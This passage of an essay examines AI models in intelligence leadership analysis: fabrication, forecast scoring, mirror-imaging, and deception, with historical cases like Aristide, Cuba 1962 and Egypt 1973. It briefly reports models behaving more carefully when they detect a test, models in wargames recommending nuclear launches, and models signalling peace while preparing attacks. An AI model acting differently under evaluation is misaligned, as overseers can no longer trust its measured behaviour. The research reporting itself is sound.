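OpenAI illustrated the argument in 2025 with results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
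| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The other model guessed less often, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. These figures show that two models with about the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. They don't estimate today's error rates, because both models are old and most questions that analysts ask are easier to look up.

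Retrieval reduces fabrication because the model can copy a date from a document instead of generating one. It does not help when the search finds nothing relevant and the model answers anyway. If the search returns documents about two officials with the same surname, the model may merge their careers into one. The model may also cite a genuine cable for a claim the cable does not support. A busy reader is less likely to notice this than an invented source, because the reference leads to a real document.

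Retrieval probably helps least with motives. Cables and newspapers often record what a leader did but not why, so retrieving more of them can simply give the model more real events to connect with invented reasons.

### How cautious are the 2026 models?

The 2026 evidence most relevant to invented motives comes from business advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on six scenarios about companies adopting AI. Each scenario contained a correlation but not enough evidence to say what had caused what. The right response was to withhold judgment, explain what was missing and suggest how to find out. Half of the 480 prompts asked for academic scrutiny and half for practical advice.

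The four models withheld judgment 91.7 to 100 percent of the time in the academic prompts, but 6.7 to 18.3 percent of the time in the advisory prompts. Among the 200 advisory prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation, only one answer remained cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider in terms of causal relationships, they became cautious again in 71.4 to 100 percent of cases.

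The models could evidently recognise weak evidence, but they rarely mentioned the weakness to someone who wanted advice. An official who asks why a leader cancelled a visit is making much the same request as a manager who wants an explanation for a board meeting. But the experiment included no questions about leaders, and the instruction to reconsider strongly hinted at the desired answer. A model might be much worse at noticing that it had invented a motive without that hint.

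A low fabrication rate in a published test may also be misleading. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A model that is more careful when a prompt looks like a test will fabricate more in real use than its score suggests. Okumura's results show how much the framing alone can matter.

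Even a low rate of fabrication makes errors likely in a long document. Suppose each factual statement in a profile has a 1 percent chance of being fabricated, independently of the others. A profile with 50 statements then has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one fabrication, and one with 200 statements has about an 87 percent chance. Most of these errors would be trivial, such as the wrong year for a minor appointment, but an error becomes a problem when a broad judgment about the leader depends on it.

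### The CIA's profile of President Aristide

A 1993 dispute shows how that can happen without AI. Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a Catholic priest, won Haiti's presidency in December 1990 with about two-thirds of the vote, and the army overthrew him in September 1991. Two years later he was in exile in Washington and was due to return to office on 30 October under a US-backed agreement.

On 20 October 1993, Brian Latell, the CIA's national intelligence officer for Latin America, briefed senators on Aristide's psychology in a secure room. The New York Review of Books reported that participants leaked much of the briefing within a day. Senator Jesse Helms announced that the CIA had confirmed his view of Aristide as a "psychopath". The Los Angeles Times' *Congress to Probe CIA-Haiti Ties* (1993) says that the CIA compiled its profile of Aristide in 1992 and had already given Congress the information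 on earlier occasions, though people often date the profile to 1993 because of this briefing. Mother Jones dates the profile to 1991 and says Congress was shown it in 1994. A model trained on both accounts could confidently give either account's dates.

The allegations have fared very differently:

| Allegation | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| A Canadian psychiatric hospital treated him in 1980 | The hospital denied it, and Aristide said he was not even in Canada that year |
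| A document set out his psychiatric history | The CIA said the document was not its own and was partly or wholly fake |
| He took lithium and Haldol, an antipsychotic | He denied it, and nobody has produced public proof |
| He suffered from depression | His followers had known this for years |
| He urged supporters to kill opponents with burning tyres | Disputed, but a recording undermines his explanation of one speech |
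| He would rule with violence if he returned | A forecast, which no medical record could settle |

The claim that a Montreal hospital had treated Aristide for psychiatric disorders was the easiest to check. According to a CBS report cited in Blum's *Haiti 1986-1994*, the hospital told the Miami Herald that it had never done so. Sojourners' *Still Fighting for Democracy in Haiti* (1994) says the newspaper proved the charge false. Both sources are sympathetic to Aristide, and Blum is a fierce critic of the CIA, but Mother Jones also reports the hospital's denial.

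It is less clear whether the false story shaped the CIA's profile. According to Mother Jones, the profile itself included the claim that Aristide had been treated in Montreal. Blum writes that the CIA disowned the medical document that members of Congress had seen but stood by its conclusion that Aristide was possibly unstable. Both accounts could be right if the agency had heard the same story from other informants. Powers (1993) wrote at the time in *Aristide's File* that the claims came from files with unknown sources, and that all, some or none of them might be true.

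There was good reason to worry about the sources. After the coup, Haitian officers reportedly showed American diplomats bottles of prescription drugs they said they had found in Aristide's bedroom. The New York Times reported that the CIA had paid key members of the military regime for information from the mid-1980s until at least the coup. Senator Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had that article reprinted in the Congressional Record with his own speech. In *Selective Leaks of Classified Information on Haiti* (DeConcini, 1993), he calls some of the CIA's conclusions debatable but says there was no evidence of fabrication or deliberate distortion, although his committee was still investigating.

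DeConcini's finding could be right even if the hospital record was false, because analysts acting in good faith can accurately report what an informant told them. The Aristide case would then be a faithful summary of a false source rather than a fabrication by the CIA, though the effect on a profile is much the same.

The true allegation also made the false one easier to believe. Aristide's supporters spoke openly of his "nervous crises", and he fell into a deep depression after attackers killed parishioners and burned his church in 1988. The false allegation, that he had stayed in a psychiatric hospital, fits that history. A fabricated item in a model's profile will often fit too, because the model generates what is likely given the rest of the file.

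An invented calculation shows how much such an item can matter. Suppose that analysts know only about a leader's depression, and put the chance that he is too unstable to govern at 20 percent. They then receive a hospital record of a kind that they would expect to find for 80 percent of leaders who are too unstable and 2 percent of those who are not. The probability rises to

$$\frac{0.80\times0.20}{0.80\times0.20+0.02\times0.80}=0.91$$

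If the record turns out to be fake, the probability should return to 20 percent. But if analysts only call the leader "unstable" in the finished profile, later readers can't tell that the judgment depended on the record. The CIA may have had enough other evidence to justify standing by its conclusion about Aristide, but outsiders couldn't judge that because the profile was secret.

In *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on Haiti* (1993), President Bill Clinton called his officials' personal experience of working with Aristide "a more valid indicator" than the allegations. Post's team had also found such first-hand accounts especially useful before Camp David. But Clinton had a policy to defend, and someone can be rational in meetings with American diplomats and still govern badly.

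The allegations also mattered in Haiti. Blum quotes a junta spokesman as saying that once the allegations were public, the regime "figured the chances of an invasion were gone". American troops landed in September 1994, and Aristide returned the next month.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can telephone a hospital to check a forecast. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, instead compares the stated probability with what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

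$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that a leader will sign a treaty and another gives 60 percent:

| Forecast | Score if he signs | Score if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

On the Brier score, where lower is better, the more confident forecaster does better if the leader signs but much worse if he doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Rhombus Power's reported 80 percent forecast of the invasion of Ukraine scores 0.04.

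Over many questions, the score rewards honesty about uncertainty. If events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 70 percent will average 0.21. One who says 90 percent will average 0.25, the same as a forecaster who always says 50 percent, so the overconfidence cancels the benefit of knowing which outcome was more likely.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose that leaders make a surprising decision in 10 of 100 cases. A forecaster who says 10 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but gives no warning of which cases are risky. A second forecaster gives 16 cases a 50 percent chance and the other 84 about 2 percent. If surprises occur in eight of the 16 and two of the 84, this forecaster is also well calibrated and scores about 0.06. That is only 0.03 better, but the second forecaster has told the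 government in advance which 16 cases were risky, and eight of the ten surprises were among them.

### Models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models and people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the models can't have seen the answers beforehand. In October 2025 the institute reported average scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. If the trend continued, the institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026.

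The 2025 score of 0.101 was already far better than guessing, which is evidence that language models can do more than produce plausible stories about the future. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best ones may already match superforecasters, but the 2025 figures cannot show whether they do.

It is much harder to say what this means for leadership analysis, because ForecastBench mixes questions about politics and conflict with others on subjects like share prices and economic statistics, and does not publish a separate score for decisions by named leaders. A model could score well by estimating how often conflict rises from one month to the next and still predict one president's decisions poorly.

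Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable either. If leaders take a dramatic step in only 5 percent of cases, a program that always predicts 5 percent will score 0.0475, which looks better than the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench.

The human benchmarks are weak too. Dekleva (2018), a psychiatrist who has profiled many leaders, writes in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* that the work of Post and others who use similar methods has not been tested against rigorous outcome measures. He also says that some of Post's predictions were wrong. Superforecasters are a demanding comparison, but they normally work from public information, so beating them would not show whether a model could do better than an analyst who also had intercepted messages.

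### Good forecasts with invented reasons

Someone who cares only about results might argue that a model's invented explanations don't matter. If events the model rates as 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time, a government can use the number and ignore the reasons. Analysts' own explanations may also be wrong, and agencies have rarely scored their forecasts carefully enough to know whether good explanations go with good predictions.

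The psychologist Henry Murray's wartime study of Hitler gives this reply some support. According to Mother Jones, Murray listed suicide among eight possible ends for Hitler and predicted he would do it at the last moment and in the most dramatic way possible. Murray also claimed to have uncovered Hitler's secret sexual fantasies by analysing some 3,000 metaphors in *Mein Kampf*. A reader could have used the suicide warning without believing the analysis of the metaphors. But a list of eight endings is not a very precise forecast, and one success can't show that the method worked.

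A model's reasons matter least for routine questions with many past results. If a model has made 500 forecasts about whether leaders will attend summits and its probabilities have matched the outcomes, an embassy planning hotel rooms has little reason to care why it expects a particular president to come. There are too few similar cases to check a model's probability that a leader will start a war. Analysts then have to rely more on the model's reasons, and an invented reason can make an untested probability look well founded.

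Officials also use explanations to decide what to do. Suppose a model correctly gives a 40 percent chance that a leader will attack his neighbour. If the leader is afraid of being attacked, sending troops to protect the neighbour might raise the risk to 60 percent. If he wants territory and expects an easy victory, the same troops might reduce it to 15 percent. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but a minister who is wrong about the motive may choose the response that makes an attack more likely.

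A claimed motive can also outlast the forecast it was meant to support. Once the deadline for an attack has passed, the 40 percent figure matters mainly to people who score forecasts, but the statement that the leader "fears encirclement" may stay in his profile for years and influence forecasts about other subjects. The agency would be safer keeping the model's probability if the model has a good record on similar questions, and treating its explanation as a hypothesis that needs separate evidence.

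### When repeated runs disagree

A forecast is also hard to use if asking the model the same question again produces a different one. In *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, an episode of the podcast Intel at the Edge, CIA veterans Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost discuss a "repeatability problem" with language models. This is a bigger problem for an agency than for most users, because a reviewer may need to reconstruct months later how an analyst reached a judgment.

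Suppose an analyst asks a model five times how likely a leader is to close a border and gets 35, 50, 60, 70 and 75 percent. On the US intelligence community's official probability scale, the first answer is "unlikely", the second is "roughly even chance" and the other three are "likely". If she had asked only once, she might have reported any of these three terms.

Averaging the five answers gives 58 percent. If the border stays open, the five separate forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.357, while the combined forecast scores a better (lower) 0.336. The difference of about 0.021 equals the variance of the five answers and would be the same if the leader closed the border. A combined forecast can therefore never score worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. It can still score badly, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all five runs share, such as relying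 on the same false report.

The average also doesn't show why the runs differed. One may have started from the leader's threats and another from the cost of closing the border. If the analyst reads all five explanations, she may find that the forecast depends on a question she can investigate, such as whether the country relies on imported fuel. She may also be tempted to keep asking until an answer matches her own view, then save only that one. This is harder to do if she decides the number of runs in advance and keeps them all.

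Asking a model the same question several times can help catch some fabrications. If it gives a different date for the same meeting each time, it is probably inventing the date. A date that stays the same may be correct, or it may be a mistake repeated on many websites that the model learned from. Setting the model to always give the same answer removes the variation but doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

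This check is weakest for motives. A model trained on thousands of articles that attribute a president's actions to wounded pride may give that explanation in all five runs. The journalists who wrote those articles had no access to his thoughts either, so the agreement mostly reflects how common the explanation is.

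## Mirror-imaging inherited from training data

When a model supplies a motive that the source documents don't mention, it draws on patterns in its training text. If people outside the leader's society wrote most of that text, the model may attribute their values and fears to the leader. Human analysts have long made a similar mistake, which intelligence officers call mirror-imaging.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the US would in the same circumstances. In 1977 US agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many officers, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed it on the grounds that the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. In 1998 American experts expected fear of US sanctions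 to stop India from testing nuclear weapons, but India tested them anyway. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have no better basis for a judgment than mirror-imaging, but says they should never put much confidence in judgments made this way.

### Errors that look similar

Suppose a president moves troops to the border a week after his neighbour signs a defence pact with a rival power. Analysts could misread him in several ways:

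| Error | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging | He won't attack, because sanctions would wreck the economy and no government would accept that. |
| Fundamental attribution error | He moved the troops because he is an aggressive man. (The pact had frightened him.) |
| Stereotyping | He will attack, because leaders from that country only understand force. |
| Assuming rationality | He will do whatever best serves his aims. (He is furious and his generals are lying to him.) |

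The fundamental attribution error, which the psychologist Lee Ross named in 1977, means explaining people's behavior by their character and neglecting their circumstances. The usual remedy is to ask what one would do in the other person's place. That can encourage mirror-imaging, because an analyst who imagines herself in a foreign leader's place may attribute her own values to that leader.

Stereotyping is the opposite of mirror-imaging, since it exaggerates the differences between people instead of overlooking them. An instruction to avoid one can therefore push an analyst or a model towards the other. Advice to remember that a foreign leader does not think like a Westerner is good only if it comes with evidence of how that leader does think.

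The assumption that leaders are rational is easy to confuse with mirror-imaging because analysts often make both mistakes at once. A leader is rational if he chooses sensibly given what he wants and believes, whatever those wants and beliefs are.

### When an attack is rational

An invented example shows the difference. A leader is considering an attack that has a 50 percent chance of success and will cost him 8, whether he wins or loses. Doing nothing is worth 0. If $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of victory and $c$ the cost, attacking is worth on average

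$$pV-c$$

An analyst who thinks victory is worth 10 calculates the value of attacking as 0.5 × 10 − 8, or −3, and concludes that only an irrational leader would attack. If the leader values victory at 30, perhaps because he sees the territory as part of his nation, attacking is worth +7. At these odds, he should attack whenever he values victory at more than 16.

Different beliefs can have the same effect as different values:

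| The leader's view | Attacking | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory is worth 10 | −3 | 0 | Wait |
| Victory is worth 30 | +7 | 0 | Attack |
| Victory is worth 10, but he thinks success is 90 percent likely | +1 | 0 | Attack |
| Victory is worth 10, but he thinks waiting will cost him 5 | −3 | −5 | Attack |

The European officials who doubted that Vladimir Putin would invade Ukraine seem to have missed one way a rational leader could decide to attack. Another rational leader might expect to lose either way and attack because waiting looks worse.

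After any attack, an analyst can make it look sensible by picking a high enough value of $V$. The figure of 30 is therefore useful only if something supports it beforehand, such as heavy losses the leader has already accepted for the same aim. When the evidence is mixed, analysts can give each value a probability. If they think there is a 25 percent chance that victory is worth 30 to the leader and a 75 percent chance that it is worth 10, the chance of an attack is 25 percent, not zero.

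### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In an estimate finished on 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet military build-up in Cuba was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They recognised that nuclear missiles on the island would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but thought that placing them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and that the Soviets knew an offensive base might provoke the US to intervene. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

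Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimate, explained the reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), a secret article that the CIA later declassified. According to Kent, the analysts considered how cautious Moscow had been in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about a Communist government in Cuba. They judged that the Soviets must be aware of this anger, and concluded that Moscow would not take such a large risk.

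The analysts assumed that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, saw the risk as Washington did, projecting their own view onto him. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a review of Kent's article in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) finds no sign that anybody checked this assumption. Khrushchev calculated that the US would not dare to act once the missiles were ready to fire. Smith describes the analysts' picture of a Soviet decision maker as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

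Kent defended the analysts by blaming Khrushchev, writing that they missed the decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He was partly right, because the analysts had judged their own government correctly. The US did react strongly, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. But the analysts needed to judge how Khrushchev expected the US to react, and they could not infer that from a correct forecast of American behaviour.

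Even with hindsight, Kent had trouble finding the motive. He speculated that Moscow thought American resolve had weakened after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the building of the Berlin Wall. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says Khrushchev saw the US as aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion.

Better searching would not have helped much in September. The CIA's inspector general later found that only eight of more than a thousand reports pointed to strategic missiles, and none of the eight had arrived in time for the estimate. But the CIA's director, John McCone, had already thought of the right answer, telling senior officials on 10 August that he believed the Soviets would take the risk.

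Kent knew about mirror-imaging. He called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of the job, and critics who presented this as a new idea irritated him. Smith concludes that knowing about such traps is not enough to avoid them.

### Saddam Hussein's ambiguity

Iraq before the 2003 war is a less certain case. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for Saddam Hussein's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and found that most of Iraq's capability had been gone since 1991. According to PBS (2004), Saddam had nevertheless wanted the world to think he had more than he did. The American broadcaster RFE/RL reported that he was deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran.

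Saddam had reasons to think this worked. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the inspectors' report, says he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s. He also thought his weapons had kept the US-led coalition from pressing beyond Kuwait in 1991, and they had played a part in crushing a revolt by Iraqi Shia later that year.

Americans probably projected onto Saddam the assumption that a leader without such weapons would prove it, since nothing could be worse for him than a war with the US. But for Saddam, proving it would also have revealed his weakness to Iran. This explanation is an inference from what the inspectors learned about Saddam, not from a record of how American analysts reasoned. Duelfer himself stressed that the US had had very little contact with Iraq and few sources there. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts with few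 sources have more gaps to fill with assumptions.

Such assumptions can also survive contrary evidence. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. In those cases, broad beliefs about what the enemy would dare to do prevailed whenever they conflicted with specific reports of preparations.

### The case that models inherit the error

A language model has no country of its own, but it could still mirror-image. The argument runs as follows:

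1. Some languages and societies contribute far more training text than others.
2. Later training rewards answers that human raters approve of, and those raters have their own values.
3. When a model lacks evidence about what a leader wants, it fills the gap with values from that text and those raters.

If this is right, a simulated Khrushchev may share the caution of the Americans who wrote about him. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

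### Do languages carry different values?

English probably makes up the largest share of most training datasets, although developers of leading models rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to measure it. The share of each language would still be only a rough guide to worldviews, because English text includes translations of Putin's speeches and articles from Chinese state media, and censors remove many opinions from Chinese-language websites.

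It matters more whether a model's judgments change with the language it uses. Earlier studies by Naous and others and by Cao and others found that they do. For example, models gave different value judgments in Arabic and English. These findings call for caution because other researchers have found that models' answers to opinion surveys can change with the wording and move towards random choice when the order of the options varies. A survey may therefore not reveal stable values at all.

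*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is a more demanding test that examines decisions. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys its opponent, Beta, and guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. The study varied how well Alpha was doing and ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

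| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Language changed how often Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro recommended a launch, as well as their wording. Two other Claude models were also more restrained in Japanese. The remaining five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no language effect, and most of them recommended a launch nearly every time.

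Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha is already winning. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93 percent when the model had to reason in English and 37 percent when it had to reason in Japanese. Both conditions used the same English scenario, so a poor translation cannot explain the difference. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the rate was 80 percent, which was not significantly different from 93 percent.

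Claude Sonnet's reasoning also differed in Japanese, where it often brought up moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. In its ordinary English runs with Alpha winning, it launched in one of the 13 that used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped the model's associations, but cannot check this against the training data, and no model mentioned either city.

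These results are good evidence that values linked to a language can affect what some models decide, but poor evidence that using a language gives access to the thinking of a country's leaders. When Alpha was winning, switching from English to French made Claude Sonnet stop launching and made Gemini Pro launch every time, so the two models can hardly both have been reflecting the same French outlook. Small instructions also had large effects. Telling Claude Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

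### What do raters add?

The clearest sign that human ratings affect models' behaviour comes from a 2024 wargame by Rivera and others. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models and was the only one not trained on human ratings. This suggests that ratings push models towards restraint, which could make them underestimate leaders who welcome a fight, although a comparison with only one such model cannot isolate the cause.

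It is harder to show that the raters' nationality matters. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, compared models from American, European and Chinese developers on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries in the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions for seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. These models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. One of the largest gaps was between two models from the same company, Meta, whose small Llama 3.1 model chose to use force much more often than the larger version did.

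*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, tests eight newer models on 151 nuclear scenarios, running every prompt five times for about 380,000 answers in all. GLM had the highest rate of recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons in a crisis, at 23 percent, and ERNIE had the lowest, at 8 percent. Both models are Chinese, which does not fit a simple theory that Chinese models share one approach to strategy and Western models another. The theory could still be true of attitudes that the scenarios do not test.

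### What models advise different countries to do

The 2025 benchmark found clear differences in the advice models gave to different countries, whereas pure mirror-imaging would make a model give every country the same advice. When the only choice was between force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the US and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern was much the same in just the scenarios that all five countries shared.

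CSIS's summary of the findings, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, attributes these differences to the training data. The study did not test that explanation, and the technical paper treats it only as a possibility.

The newer results point in a different direction:

| Country receiving advice | Average share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% |
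| Pakistan | 20% |
| United States | 10% |

Nearly all of these answers were threats, and recommendations to use nuclear weapons stayed below 2 percent for every model. The US had the lowest average of the nine countries, although in 2025 it was among the countries that models most often advised to use force. The two benchmarks tested different models and covered different weapons, so their results do not contradict each other, but they are hard to explain by a single lean for or against the West.

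Jensen and colleagues warn against calling the newer differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A model that takes account of this promise is not simply treating China like the US, but it may rely too heavily on a stated policy, which a leader can abandon in a crisis.

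All these figures measure what models recommend, which is only indirect evidence of how they would judge an adversary's intentions. A human adviser could urge Putin not to invade Ukraine and still expect him to do it. A model might likewise recommend restraint to Russia because its training text condemns Russian attacks, and predict an attack for the same reason. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Such a bias could produce a hostile stereotype of a Russian leader as easily as a mirror image.

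### Making a model less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter's experiment shows why advice and assessment need different tests. They repeated part of Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing eight countries over 14 days. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as starting peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, and averaged ten games for each setting. The average score was 6.37 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average to 3.33, and asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76.

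This is encouraging for someone who wants advice from a model, because a simple instruction reduced the average by more than half and eliminated the nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter therefore argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, though they tested only one small model with limited safety training.

The same result is a problem for anyone trying to predict what a foreign leader will do. The study measured aggression, not accuracy, so it does not show whether 6.37 or 2.76 is closer to how a particular leader would behave. A calmer model would be a worse guide to a leader who has already decided on war. An agency that adds a de-escalation instruction to all its tools could be building its own preferences into its assessments.

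### Do models project their preferences onto leaders?

The last step of the inheritance argument matters most for intelligence work but has the least direct evidence. Some older results support it. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents in a US–China crisis game that Lamparth and others published in 2024. In the European Parliament study by Kreutner and colleagues, the best model did worst on the far left and far right. This is what one would expect if the model starts from a moderate, cooperative position and moves only part of the way towards the person it is imitating.

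Payne studied whether models form distinct pictures of their opponents or project their own reasoning onto them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Payne reports that the models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

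This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only picture an opponent who wants what they want. But every opponent was another language model, sometimes a copy of the same one, so even excellent forecasts would not show that a model can predict a person. The models also never made a concession or withdrew, even under acute pressure, whereas real leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did when he removed his missiles from Cuba. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

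### The case that models could reduce mirror-imaging

A language model is trained on far more Russian, Arabic and Chinese text than any analyst could read, including many accounts of leaders who did what foreigners thought irrational. If one had existed in 1962, an analyst could have asked it what Khrushchev would have to believe for missiles in Cuba to be worth the risk. It might have answered that he expected Washington to accept them once they were ready to fire. Analysts would still have had little evidence for this, but they would have had a specific assumption to check. People can do this exercise without a model, but they may be inclined to defend their own earlier estimates.

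It is less clear that asking a model to adopt a worldview makes its forecasts more accurate. Touchent's experiment shows that telling a model which language to reason in can change its decision, and the nuclear benchmark shows that naming a different country can too. Neither study compared the changed answer with what a real leader did. Even a substantive change may not be an improvement, because the model may have replaced a mirror image with a stereotype. Kent described an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff, which included former Communists. The group produced "impeccable Marxist solutions", which he thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored.

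More foreign-language text also cannot supply what a leader has kept out of writing. The inspectors found that Saddam had no written plan for reviving his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that his lieutenants understood this was his goal from having known him for years and from his occasional spoken remarks. Many of his senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons.

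A direct test would ask a model, in separate questions, what a leader should do about a choice he has not yet made and how likely he is to do it. Suppose the model advises restraint in 100 cases and the leaders escalate in 30 of them. If it gave escalation an average chance of only 15 percent, its forecasts were too close to its own advice. A general tendency to underestimate escalation could produce the same figure, so the test also needs cases in which the model advises escalation. If its forecasts of escalation are too high in those cases, they are probably biased toward its own advice. Researchers could then repeat the forecasts with a description of each leader's worldview and see whether the errors shrink.

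## Deception aimed at the model

Mirror-imaging is an honest mistake, but a leader who knows that foreigners are making it can encourage it. Intelligence officers use the term "denial and deception" for an adversary's efforts to mislead them. Denial means hiding the truth, for instance by keeping an order off the telephone, and deception means planting a falsehood, such as a story that the troops at the border are only on exercise.

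A model can repeat a planted falsehood in the same confident tone as one it has invented, but the two need different checks. An analyst can expose an invented meeting by looking for the source document, but a planted story comes with a document, often several, and the model may quote them accurately. An adversary will also prefer to plant falsehoods on subjects where a wrong judgment helps him most.

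### Egypt before the October 1973 war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an American post-mortem from that December, which found that the evidence of a coming attack, though not conclusive, had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate".

Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* blames the failure to foresee the 1973 war largely on this preconception, which became known as "the concept". American analysts had a preconception of their own. They had reports that Anwar Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose militarily, but judged that he would not, according to CIA's *President Nixon and the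 Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*.

Egypt and Syria gave both services reasons to keep thinking so. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) lists several of their measures. In September they welcomed Henry Kissinger's peace initiatives. They planted items in a Lebanese newspaper about neglected Soviet equipment along the Suez Canal. Syria dug its tanks in as if to resist a retaliatory attack. These measures fit what the Israelis already believed, since the concept led them to expect a poorly maintained army.

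King Hussein of Jordan gave the Israelis a better clue. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that he told them Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, found the status quo untenable. A leader who cannot bear to wait may attack even if he expects to lose, the possibility the Americans had dismissed.

It is hard to say how much the deception added. The concept alone might have misled analysts, and British and American officials arguably understood Sadat's wish for war quite well and mainly underestimated his army. But the planted stories about neglected equipment would have encouraged that error too.

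### Three routes to a model

The simplest route is the leader's own speeches. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 20 percent, and the leader then gives a conciliatory speech. A model assumes that 90 percent of peaceful leaders would give such a speech, but only 30 percent of leaders planning an attack. The probability falls to

$$\frac{0.30\times0.20}{0.30\times0.20+0.90\times0.80}=0.08$$

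A language model might lower its estimate of the chance of a surprise attack from 20 percent after processing a leader's conciliatory speeches. If leaders who plan surprise attacks are just as likely to give such speeches as leaders who don't, the estimate should have stayed at 20 percent. A leader can cause this error without knowing that anybody uses a model. Vladimir Putin's assurance to Emmanuel Macron before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine could have had this effect.

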